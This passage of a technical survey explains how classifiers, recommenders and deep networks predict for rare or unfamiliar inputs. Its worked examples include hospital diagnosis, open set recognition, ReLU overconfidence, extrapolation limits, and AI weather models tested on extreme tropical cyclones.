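A model can classify cases of an unseen type correctly if a general rule covers them. In Feldman's example no rule does, so the model has to guess among ten classes and is wrong nine times in ten. About 17% of future cases belong to unseen types, so the unavoidable error is about 15%.

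Facts such as birthdays also follow no rule. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applied the Good–Turing estimate to language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training on text. Later training can teach the model to say "I don't know", but they point out that most tests give that answer no more credit than a wrong one, which rewards guessing.

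Recent evidence is consistent with this account. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations in which false statements increased with the share of new facts in the training data, as the theory predicts. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked language models about concepts that do not exist and found that the models behaved much as they do with rare real concepts.

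### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Sagawa and colleagues could measure worst-group accuracy because they knew the background of every image. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) exam examines what happens when nobody has recorded the relevant groups, using a network trained to detect 14 conditions in 112,120 chest X-rays. One of the conditions was pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

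The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The network's AUROC for detecting pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure hid the weaker performance on the rest. The drain is a shortcut that fails for the patients who most need a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless.

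A network can do worse on some cases because they are rare or because they are subtle, and the results can look similar. Another network found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 that were hard to see. Those 38 made up 6% of the fractures but about a third of the ones it missed.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find hidden subgroups automatically, by grouping test images with similar representations and comparing the groups' error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 84% of the cases in the low-error group and 17% of those in the high-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, the groups did not correspond to the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

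*Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures do not always follow recorded categories such as age and sex. A labelled group's accuracy is also an average, so it can hide poor performance on some cases within the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest Waterbirds group. Worst-group accuracy then fell noticeably for most of the methods it compared, including some designed to protect small groups.

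### Models that tie on the test set

If errors on rare cases barely change the average, models with the same average can perform very differently on those cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem *underspecification*, because the training data and the test score do not determine which of many different models a designer gets. One network might recognize heart failure in young patients from the marker of heart strain, while another relies on age and misses every such case. If heart failure in the young is rare enough, the two networks will have practically the same test score, and the hospital could choose either.

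Seemingly minor choices can determine how well a network handles unfamiliar cases. The networks that Chou and colleagues compared performed equally well on familiar classes but not on new ones. They differed in design, optimization method, and settings such as the size of each training step. A designer who picks these settings by test accuracy alone has no reason to prefer the values that work better on unfamiliar cases.

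A larger test set helps only if it contains enough exceptions. The hospital would need roughly 30 patients of a rare type to distinguish a model that is correct for 60% of such patients from one that is correct for 90%. If the type makes up 1 in 10,000 admissions, an ordinary test set would have to include about 300,000 patients to contain that many.

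## What do support vector machines and matrix factorization predict for a case unlike any in training?

A model makes a prediction even for a patient who resembles no training record, or for a viewer who has rated nothing. The training data contain almost no evidence about such cases, so the prediction depends mainly on the model's formula. The formulas for support vector machines and matrix factorization are simple enough that we can work out these predictions in advance.

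### Far from every training record

The support vector machine computes a score for a patient *x*, and the sign of the score decides the diagnosis:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, k(x_i,x)+b$$

Here *y*ᵢ is +1 if training patient *i* had pneumonia and −1 if they had heart failure. The kernel *k* measures how similar that patient is to *x*, αᵢ is the weight of the record (zero unless it is a support vector), and *b* is a constant. Training requires the weights of the two classes to have equal totals, so the sum of αᵢ*y*ᵢ is zero.

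The *linear kernel* multiplies two patients' values feature by feature and adds up the products. The SVM's score then reduces to a weighted sum with one coefficient per feature, plus a constant, and it grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, without limit. Suppose a model trained only on adults predicts pneumonia from age alone, with a score of 0.05 × (60 − age). An 18-year-old gets 2.1, the highest score of any adult, and a six-year-old gets 2.7. Designers often convert scores to probabilities with a curve that rises with the score. The model would then give the child a higher probability of pneumonia than it gives any adult.

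An unusual input can also leave the score unchanged. Suppose the records include a blood clot test, coded 0 for negative and 1 for positive, that was negative for every training patient. With a linear kernel, a feature's coefficient is the sum of αᵢ*y*ᵢ times the feature's value in each record. If that value is the same in every record, the coefficient is zero, because the αᵢ*y*ᵢ sum to zero. A positive test therefore has no effect on the diagnosis.

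With a *Gaussian kernel*, by contrast, all patients far enough from the support vectors get the same diagnosis. The kernel measures the similarity of two patients as exp(−*r*²/2σ²), where *r* is the distance between them and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity fades. Similarity is 1 for identical patients, 0.61 at a distance of one bandwidth, 0.01 at three and about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at five. If a patient is at least five bandwidths from all of 1,000 support vectors, and no weight exceeds 1, the weighted sum of similarities is at most 0.004, so the score is practically equal to *b*.

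In a limiting case, *b* depends only on how common each diagnosis is in the training records. Suppose the bandwidth is so narrow that each record resembles only itself, and the weights have no upper limit. The score of record *i* is then αᵢ*y*ᵢ + *b*, and training sets it to +1 for pneumonia and −1 for heart failure. Each pneumonia record therefore has weight 1 − *b*, and each heart-failure record has weight 1 + *b*. The total weights of the two groups must be equal, so *b* is the number of pneumonia records minus the number of heart-failure records, divided by the number of all records. With 4,000 pneumonia and 6,000 heart-failure records, *b* is −0.2, and every distant patient gets the more common diagnosis. This model would diagnose a sufficiently unusual child with heart failure, whereas the linear model predicted pneumonia.

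Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, prove that a Gaussian-kernel machine assigns the positive class to a limited region if and only if *b* is negative. If *b* is positive, the positive class covers everything far from the data. Across 22 datasets, *b* was negative in 98.5% of classifiers trained to separate one class from all the others, but in only 50.3% of those trained on pairs of classes. The limiting case predicts a similar pattern, because one class is usually outnumbered by all the others together, while two classes of equal size give a *b* of zero. Mendes Júnior and colleagues offer a related explanation, that examples of many other classes tend to surround those of a single class.

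With many features, a patient has to be very unusual before the score approaches *b*. A common default setting makes 2σ² equal to the number of features. With 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two ordinary patients is about 2,000, so their similarity is e⁻², or about 0.14. Shifting one feature by 3 standard deviations adds 9 to the squared distance on average, which lowers the similarity by only about 1%. To be five bandwidths from a typical record, a patient would need one feature shifted by about 100 standard deviations, or all 1,000 shifted by about 3. A patient with one dangerously abnormal value therefore gets nearly the same score as if that value were normal.

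### Limiting how far a label reaches

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, formalized the problem of labels that extend far beyond the data. Their example is a classifier trained to separate dogs from birds and frogs. A linear boundary gives the label "dog" to everything on one side of it, which can include a raccoon. They define *open space* as the region far from known data, and *open space risk* as the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies in open space:

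$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

In this formula, *f*(*x*) is 1 if the classifier labels *x* "dog" and 0 otherwise, *O* is the open space labeled "dog", and *S*ₒ is a large ball that contains both *O* and the training examples of dogs.

Suppose the training data fill a ball, and *S*ₒ is a ball with the same centre and twice the radius. With *d* features, a flat boundary through the centre has an open space risk of 1 − (1/2)^*d*, which is 75% for two features and 99.9% for ten. As *S*ₒ grows, the risk approaches 100% for any number of features.

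Their remedy, the *1-vs-set machine*, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, on the far side of the dogs. Only inputs between the two boundaries get the label. Training starts with the boundaries just enclosing the positive examples, then moves them to balance errors on the training data against a penalty on the distance between the boundaries. In the hospital, such a model could reject the six-year-old, because the child's score of 2.7 is higher than any adult's.

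Scheirer and colleagues tested the 1-vs-set machine on photographs, taking the training images from one dataset and the negative test images from another. In one series of tests, classifiers had to recognize one class among 88 after training on examples of that class and as few as three of the other 87. With three, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false identifications than an ordinary linear machine and 10,377 fewer than a machine with a Gaussian kernel, so a Gaussian kernel alone did not solve the problem. They also tested face verification with 12 known people. The 1-vs-set machine and the ordinary linear machine did about equally well when the test included only those 12, but the 1-vs-set machine did significantly better when it also included strangers.

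The slab still extends without end in every direction parallel to its two boundaries, so it occupies infinite space, as *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out. Scheirer and colleagues assign it an open space risk of zero because it takes up a vanishing share of the ball as the ball grows. But their formula divides by the labelled region, not by the whole ball, which makes the slab's risk approach 1, since nearly all of a very long slab is far from the data. A patient whose abnormality lies parallel to the boundaries, such as the one with the positive clot test, gets an ordinary score and is not flagged.

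Scheirer and colleagues called their method only a first step. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) reports that for a later method, they defined open space as everything outside balls of a fixed radius around the training points. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) explains that under this later method, an input's probability of belonging to a known class falls as the input moves away from known data. The method includes a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that the training data occupy.

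Mendes Júnior and colleagues instead add a multiple of *b* to the objective that training minimizes, which pushes *b* below zero. They train one classifier per class with a Gaussian kernel. An input far from all the data then gets a negative answer from every classifier, and the system reports it as unknown. Their method came first on most of the measures they used, though two competitors were close behind. The method guarantees only that each class covers a finite region. With 1,000 features and a wide bandwidth, that region can still include patients with extremely abnormal values. The guarantee also holds only if the system can answer "unknown". If it has to choose between pneumonia and heart failure, one of the two must cover all the remaining space.

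### When the unusual case is in the training data

An unusual record can also distort what a support vector machine predicts for ordinary patients. Training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

where *w* holds the coefficients and *C* sets how much errors on the training records matter. The second term is the hinge loss, which has no upper limit.

Suppose a model scores patients by temperature alone, as 2 × (temperature − 38 °C), and a positive score predicts pneumonia. If the mistyped temperature of 101 °C belongs to a heart-failure patient, that record has a score of 126 and a hinge loss of 127. Training could reduce this loss to about 1, the loss of a record exactly on the boundary, by making the model ignore temperature. This would lower the total loss if the losses on the other records rose by less than 126 in total. *Breakdown Point of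 Robust Support Vector Machine* (Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda, 2014) describes how the most badly misclassified records have a large effect on the boundary.

The constant *C* provides some protection against corrupted records, because no record's weight αᵢ can exceed it. But with a linear kernel, a record affects the coefficients in proportion to its weight times its feature values. A temperature 63 degrees above the boundary can therefore have a far larger effect than one a degree above it, even if both records have the maximum weight. With a Gaussian kernel, similarity is never above 1, so a record's term changes any patient's score by at most *C*, and the scores of distant patients by almost nothing. A corrupted record far from the others therefore mainly affects predictions near it, apart from any change it causes in *b* and the other weights.

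Theory supports this distinction. Statisticians use the *influence function* to measure the effect of adding a tiny amount of contamination at one point. *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007) shows that in regression with a Gaussian kernel, the influence is bounded exactly when the slope of the loss is bounded. Squared error has an unbounded slope. The hinge loss has a slope of at most 1, but the basic proofs do not cover it because it has a corner. *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) gives an explicit upper limit on the influence for smooth losses and points to extensions for losses with corners.

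A bounded influence function doesn't guarantee safety when a substantial share of the records is corrupt. Statisticians measure robustness to such corruption by the *breakdown point*, the largest amount of contamination at which the fitted model still carries information about the clean data. Kanamori and colleagues note that convex losses (those that never curve downwards), such as the hinge loss, do not give robust models by this standard. They propose a method that sets aside a chosen share of the records, those with the worst scores, while fitting the rest. They prove that its breakdown point equals that share if its settings satisfy certain inequalities.

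Another approach is to cap the loss. The *ramp loss* equals the hinge loss up to a limit, usually 1, and stays constant beyond it. The patient recorded at 101 °C then has a loss of 1 instead of 127. *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* (2019) explains that this cap prevents a noisy record from having more influence than any other misclassified record.

The cap makes the loss non-convex, so training can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Minimizing the number of errors directly is even harder. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025) notes that bounded losses can make training prohibitively slow, and that the hinge loss performs well when there is little noise. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and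 sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss*, use a capped loss with a smooth transition to its limit, and speed up training by processing only a small active subset of records at each step. They report higher accuracy and better resistance to noise than five other methods.

Capping the loss can also make training ignore valid exceptions. A ramp loss with a limit of 1 stays at 1 for every record on the wrong side of the boundary. If the model misclassifies the 22-year-old with heart failure, a small change in its coefficients leaves her loss at 1, so her record does not affect the direction of training. The cap keeps the typing error from affecting training in the same way. A designer who caps the loss therefore gives up some of the benefit that Feldman found in memorizing rare examples, unless someone first checks which unusual records are correct.

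### A viewer with few ratings

Matrix factorization has a default answer too. Practical versions usually add three terms for general tendencies to the product of the viewer's and the film's vectors:

$$\hat r_{ui}=\mu+b_u+b_i+p_u\cdot q_i$$

The predicted rating of film *i* by viewer *u* starts from μ, the average of all ratings. The term *b*_*u* measures how generous the viewer is, and *b*_*i* measures how popular the film is. The vectors *p*_*u* and *q*_*i* describe the viewer's tastes and the film's characteristics. If the average is 3.5, the film is popular (+0.4), the viewer is strict (−0.2) and their vectors match well (+0.5), the prediction is 4.2 stars.

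Training minimizes the squared errors on the known ratings plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squares of all the bias terms and vector entries. A new viewer has no ratings, so only the penalty applies to *b*_*u* and *p*_*u*, and it is lowest when both are zero. The prediction becomes μ + *b*_*i*, roughly the film's average rating, so every new viewer gets the same predictions, whatever their tastes. This *cold-start problem* also affects new films, for which the prediction is μ + *b*_*u*, roughly the viewer's own average.

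The penalty also keeps viewers with few ratings close to this default. If a viewer rates every film 2 stars above the default, and everything except *b*_*u* is held fixed, the best value of *b*_*u* after *n* ratings is 2*n*/(*n* + λ). With λ = 5, that is 0.33 after one rating and 1.6 after 20. This is sensible for most viewers, since one high rating may be a fluke, but for a viewer who really is unusual, the first predictions mostly reflect other people's ratings.

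### Tastes that few people share

More ratings do not help every unusual viewer. Suppose a model without film biases gives two films identical vectors because nearly everyone who likes one likes the other. As long as the vectors stay identical, the model must predict the same deviation *t* from the baseline for both films, however many ratings a viewer gives. If a viewer rates the first film 2 stars above the baseline and the second 2 stars below it, the squared error (2 − *t*)² + (−2 − *t*)² = 8 + 2*t*² is smallest when *t* is 0. The model therefore predicts that the viewer is neutral about both films and is wrong by 2 stars each time. If the viewer's other ratings pull *t* away from 0, the average error is still at least 2 stars, because one prediction worsens by at least as much as the other improves.

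The two films will get different vectors if enough viewers disagree with the majority in the same way. To calculate how many are needed in a simple case, suppose the table is complete, *n* viewers rate the two films +2 and −2 and match the baseline on everything else, and all other viewers rate the two films alike. The strength of the minority's pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or √(8*n*). With a penalty of λ on the squared vector entries, the best fit reduces the strength of each pattern by λ and removes any pattern weaker than that. If λ is 10, the minority needs at least 13 members before the model represents their taste. Limiting the number of entries in each vector has a similar effect, because vectors with ten entries can represent only the ten strongest patterns.

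Recommender researchers call viewers who fit no group *grey sheep*. Their vectors can combine only the patterns in the film vectors, and the model treats everything else in their ratings as noise. If a viewer has rated 100 films and the deviations are unrelated to those patterns, a vector of 10 numbers will explain about 10% of their variation by chance. A designer could therefore identify grey sheep by their high error on the ratings they have already given. This check fails for viewers with few ratings. With ten ratings and a weak penalty, a vector of 10 numbers can usually fit them all exactly, even if it doesn't help predict the viewer's opinion of other films.

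### Ratings that are missing for a reason

The default prediction for a new viewer relies on the film's average rating, which can be misleading because people choose what to watch and rate. Standard training treats the missing ratings as *missing at random*, meaning that, given the observed ratings, the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what it would have been.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested this assumption with data they collected in 2006 from users of Yahoo's internet radio service. In a survey of 5,400 listeners, 65% said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. About 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 37% for songs they feel neutral about. Each listener then rated ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000. Four- and five-star ratings were many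 times rarer among these than among the ratings the same listeners had chosen to give.

Using ratings from 400 of these listeners, Marlin and colleagues estimated that the service had recorded 22.5% of the five-star opinions and only 1.4% of the one-star opinions. Many listeners also said they often rate songs they hate, so part of the gap probably arises because the service played them few such songs. If half of all listeners would give a song five stars and the other half one star, the true average would be 3, but at these rates the recorded ratings would average about 4.8. A model that relies on this average would recommend the song to every new listener, although half of them would hate it.

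Marlin and colleagues trained models on about 218,000 ratings that listeners had chosen to give and tested them on 50,000 ratings of random songs. A model that ignored why ratings were missing was wrong by 1.21 stars on average. Adding the estimated recording rates reduced the error to 0.71. They used a mixture model, which sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes, so matrix factorization may not improve by the same amount. But they note that non-random missing data can bias matrix factorization in the same way.

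Adding groups made the model that ignored the missing ratings more complex. It then fitted its training data better but did slightly worse on randomly chosen songs. An ordinary test would not have revealed the decline, because the held-out ratings it uses are also ones that listeners chose to give.

Importance weighting can correct the average in the example by counting each five-star rating about 4 times (1/0.225) and each one-star rating about 71 times (1/0.014), which brings the average back to 3. But the service has to know the recording rates. When Marlin and colleagues made the model learn these rates during training, it predicted better than the model that ignored them, but its error was still far above 0.71. The best results required a small set of ratings for randomly chosen songs.

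### Corrupted entries

The squared error makes matrix factorization sensitive to single bad entries. If someone enters a rating of 4 as 40, the 36-star error adds as much to the total squared error as 1,296 one-star errors. For a film with 20 ratings, this entry raises the average by 1.8 stars, and the service will recommend the film to new viewers. A rating service can reject values above 5, but a table of laboratory measurements may have no clear limit.

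*Robust principal component analysis* (robust PCA) handles such entries by splitting the table into two parts. One part, *L*, contains a few patterns that many rows share, and the other, *S*, contains large deviations in a small number of cells. For a complete table *M*, the method solves

$$\min_{L,S}\;\lVert L\rVert_* + \lambda \lVert S\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad L+S=M$$

The first term adds up the strengths of the patterns in *L*, and the second adds up the absolute sizes of the entries in *S*. The penalty on an entry in *S* grows in proportion to its size rather than its square, so the method can put the mistyped 40 there without distorting the shared patterns to fit it. It recovers both parts exactly under certain conditions, mainly that the bad cells are few and scattered and that no pattern in *L* is concentrated in a few rows or columns.

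A rare taste can violate the last condition. A viewer who loves one of two similar films and hates the other differs from the majority in only two cells, so the method is likely to put both ratings in *S*, along with the typing errors. It then predicts the majority's opinion for this viewer. But a grey sheep's deviations fill a whole row instead of a few scattered cells. Variants of robust PCA that treat entire rows as outliers can identify such a viewer, but they don't predict what the viewer would like.

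## What do deep networks predict beyond the range of their training data?

A deep network's formula also determines what it predicts far from its training data, but the prediction depends on the type of network and on how the input differs from the training examples. Many networks use the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The graph of such a network's output consists of flat pieces joined at kinks.

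Suppose a very small network diagnoses patients from their temperature *T* alone. Its logit for pneumonia minus its logit for heart failure is

$$g(T) = -1 + \max(0,\,T-37) - 0.5\,\max(0,\,T-39)$$

Below 37 °C both ReLU terms are zero, so the gap is −1 and softmax gives pneumonia a probability of 27%. The gap rises by 1 per degree between 37 and 39 °C, and by 0.5 per degree above that. At 41 °C it is 2, which gives a probability of 88%. For the record with the mistyped temperature of 101 °C, the gap is 32 and the probability is about 10⁻¹⁴ below 1.

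### Why confidence can approach 100%

Larger ReLU networks behave the same way. Each ReLU is either on (positive) or off (zero), so a network with *N* of them has at most 2^*N* combinations of on and off. Each combination that occurs applies in one convex, flat-sided region of the input space. Within that region, every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the input features plus a constant.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this structure to prove that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. Take a patient *x* and multiply all the feature values by a growing number α. The patient then moves along a straight ray. A ray that leaves a region without dents can never re-enter it, and there are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one region for good. In that region,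 the gap between the logits of classes *k* and *j* is

$$f_k(\alpha x)-f_j(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)\cdot x+(a_k-a_j)$$

where *v* holds a class's weights in the region and *a* is its constant. Unless (*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ)·*x* is exactly zero, the gap grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the probability of the leading class approaches 100%.

The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in a region. The small network breaks this assumption below 37 °C, where both of its ReLUs are off, so it gives pneumonia the same 27% at 30 °C and at −50 °C. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine identical weights occurring in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

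The proof also requires features that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, but it does apply to a hospital record in which a clerk can type any number. The hospital could remove this particular danger by rejecting temperatures above 45 °C.

Adjusting the output after training doesn't solve the problem. Designers often make a network less confident by dividing all its logits by a constant. Dividing by 10 would lower the probability for the mistyped record to 96%, but it would also lower the probability for the patient at 41 °C to 55%, and a large enough input would still produce a confidence of nearly 100%. For images, Hein and colleagues instead change the training so that half of the images in each step are noise and the loss penalizes confident predictions on the noise. They report that this greatly reduces confidence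 on noise and on unrelated images, while the test error on the original task stays similar.

A network built from Gaussian similarities, like those in the support vector machine, becomes less confident as inputs get farther from its training data. Hein and colleagues prove that its class probabilities all approach the same value, and they calculate how far away an input has to be for the probabilities to come within a given margin of that value. If there are two classes and the absolute differences between their weights add up to 100, both probabilities are between 45% and 55% once a patient is about 3.7 bandwidths from every training record.

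### When a straight line is the right answer

The finite number of regions guarantees only that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear, which might happen far beyond any realistic patient. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it happens almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to trained networks' predictions there explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for an idealized two-layer network of infinite width, the slope approaches a constant at least as fast as 1/*t* approaches zero, where *t* is the distance along the ray.

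A network trained on a curve therefore goes wrong soon after the training data end. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute *x*² from examples between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network roughly follows the line 6*x* − 9, which gives 27 instead of 36 at *x* = 6 and about 1,200 instead of 40,000 at *x* = 200. Networks with other functions in place of the ReLU failed too. One with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. One with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models, predicted about 1,100 at *x* = 200.

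A straight continuation is correct if the true relation is linear. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions well under many training settings and, with suitable settings, could also extrapolate a sum of absolute values. The networks failed on squares, cosines and square roots. Even to extrapolate a linear function, they need training data that extend in every direction from the origin. Errors outside the training range became much larger when the researchers held one feature constant during training or restricted some features to one sign.

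The blood clot test, which a linear support vector machine ignores, is one such constant feature because it was negative for every training patient. In a deep network, training changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the value of its input feature, which is always 0 for this test. The test's weights therefore keep their random starting values, except that a penalty on large weights may shrink them. A positive result would then affect the diagnosis through weights that were not learned from any patient's record.

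### Drift towards a constant

In networks with many input features, by contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*). This constant is the prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it gives each class a probability equal to that class's share of the training data. If a network were trained on 4,000 pneumonia records and 6,000 heart-failure records, a patient sufficiently unlike those in the records would get about 40% for pneumonia and 60% for heart failure.

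The researchers tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. To measure how far a set of test inputs had shifted, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish those inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant. The Amazon reviews dataset is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers kept only misclassified reviews in its shifted test set, and networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes even without a shift.

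Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training tunes the weights to a small number of patterns that the training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so the products are smaller, and the effect grows from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. They measured this shrinkage in trained networks. They also calculated what the networks would predict if the numbers entering a late layer were all zero, and the result was close to the constant that predictions drift toward.

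In a simplified network with two classes, they prove that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points with the smallest margin. If these points contain the two classes in the same proportions as the whole training set, the bias reflects those proportions. The constant *b* played a similar role in the support vector machine with a very narrow bandwidth.

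Predicting each class at its share of the training data is cautious only if no class dominates. If 98% of the training patients had heart failure, a network that fell back on these shares would assign a 98% probability of heart failure to a patient unlike those it was trained on.

Designers can also choose what a network does with inputs unlike its training data. Kang and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of photographs to predict the reward for each possible action. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. Always choosing the same label would earn an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so a network that ignores its input should abstain. The network abstained more often as the researchers added more noise to the photographs. An ordinary classifier under the same rules almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label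 in its training data.

Predictions don't always drift towards the constant. *Adversarial* inputs, which are altered deliberately to mislead a network, produced larger internal signals than normal inputs and moved the predictions away from the constant. The same happened when the researchers added speckled noise to photographs of faces and used a network to predict each person's age. The predicted ages rose as the noise increased, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. When the researchers blurred the faces instead, the predictions drifted towards the constant.

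### Which behaviour to expect

Hein and colleagues keep an input's direction fixed and increase its size, while Kang and colleagues mostly change the pattern and keep the size within ordinary limits. Both effects can occur in one network. Suppose the gap between two logits is 5 times the input's size in a familiar direction and 0.1 times its size in an unfamiliar one. At size 1, the network is 99% confident about the familiar input and 52% confident about the unfamiliar one. At size 50, the gap for the unfamiliar input is also 5, so the network is 99% confident about it too.

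The kind of change in the input is a better explanation for the difference than the one Rocha and colleagues give. They attribute it partly to the limited range of softmax probabilities and partly to normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network. But softmax probabilities can still approach 100%, and Kang and colleagues found the same trends in networks without normalization layers.

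| Network and input | Typical prediction |
|---|---|
| ReLU classifier, feature values grow without limit | One class approaches 100% |
| ReLU network predicting a quantity, curved relation | A straight line that leaves the true curve |
| ReLU network predicting a quantity, linear relation, training data in every direction | Approximately correct |
| Sigmoid network predicting a quantity | Levels off |
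| Gaussian-similarity network, input far from all training records | Equal probabilities for all classes |
| Many features, ordinary size, unfamiliar pattern | Often drifts towards the training average |
| Input that strongly triggers a learned pattern by accident or design | Can move away from the average, sometimes with high confidence |

At the hospital, a typing error would most likely cause the first of these behaviours. A scan from an unfamiliar machine would more likely cause the drift, unless the scan contains something that looks like a sign of disease.

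### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting is a harder test, because researchers can compare networks with physics-based models on the same rare events. An AI weather model takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model.

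In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from weak cyclones how strong ones develop. They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes less computation to train than its newer rivals. They measured a cyclone's strength by its sea-level air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. In the ERA5 weather dataset, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Categories 3 to 5, and they counted a storm as Category 5 if it stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. These categories only approximate the official ones, which depend on wind speed.

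The researchers made five versions of the training data from 1979 to 2015.

| Training set | What they removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random removal | The same number of samples, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in that basin |
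| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in that basin |

They trained five networks on each training set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each network forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states, which gives 5,100 forecasts per training set from each starting time.

The networks trained on the full data forecast the storms fairly well, but tended to make them too weak. Those trained after random removal did about as well, so losing a quarter of the data had little effect by itself. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the predicted storm intensified at first, but this slowed sharply near that threshold and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the storm had passed the threshold, the networks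 predicted that it would weaken. Sun and colleagues describe this as relaxing towards the intensities in the training data.

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from networks whose training data included strong cyclones predicted that the pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. All the forecasts from networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa for five days, so their agreement would have falsely reassured a warning service. These networks predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in their output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

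The usual measures of accuracy did not reveal the problem either. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The networks' training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but no tropical cyclones with very low pressure. This missing combination is like the case of the 22-year-old whose age and marker level are each common but do not normally occur together. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released as water vapour condenses. Pressure and wind are also related differently in the two kinds of storm.

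Removing strong cyclones from only one basin harmed the forecasts less. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still predicted that all the tested storms there would intensify, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms, their forecasts were about as good as those of the networks trained on the full data. The networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also did much better in that basin than the networks trained without any strong cyclones. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned in one ocean to similar storms in another, even though its inputs implicitly reveal the location.

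The experiment covers one model and one type of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect similar results from other AI weather models because those models learn in much the same way, but did not retrain any of them.

### Records in heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested several existing models on many more events. They divided the world into grid cells and looked for values in 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for the same cell and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate weather events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells and at several times.

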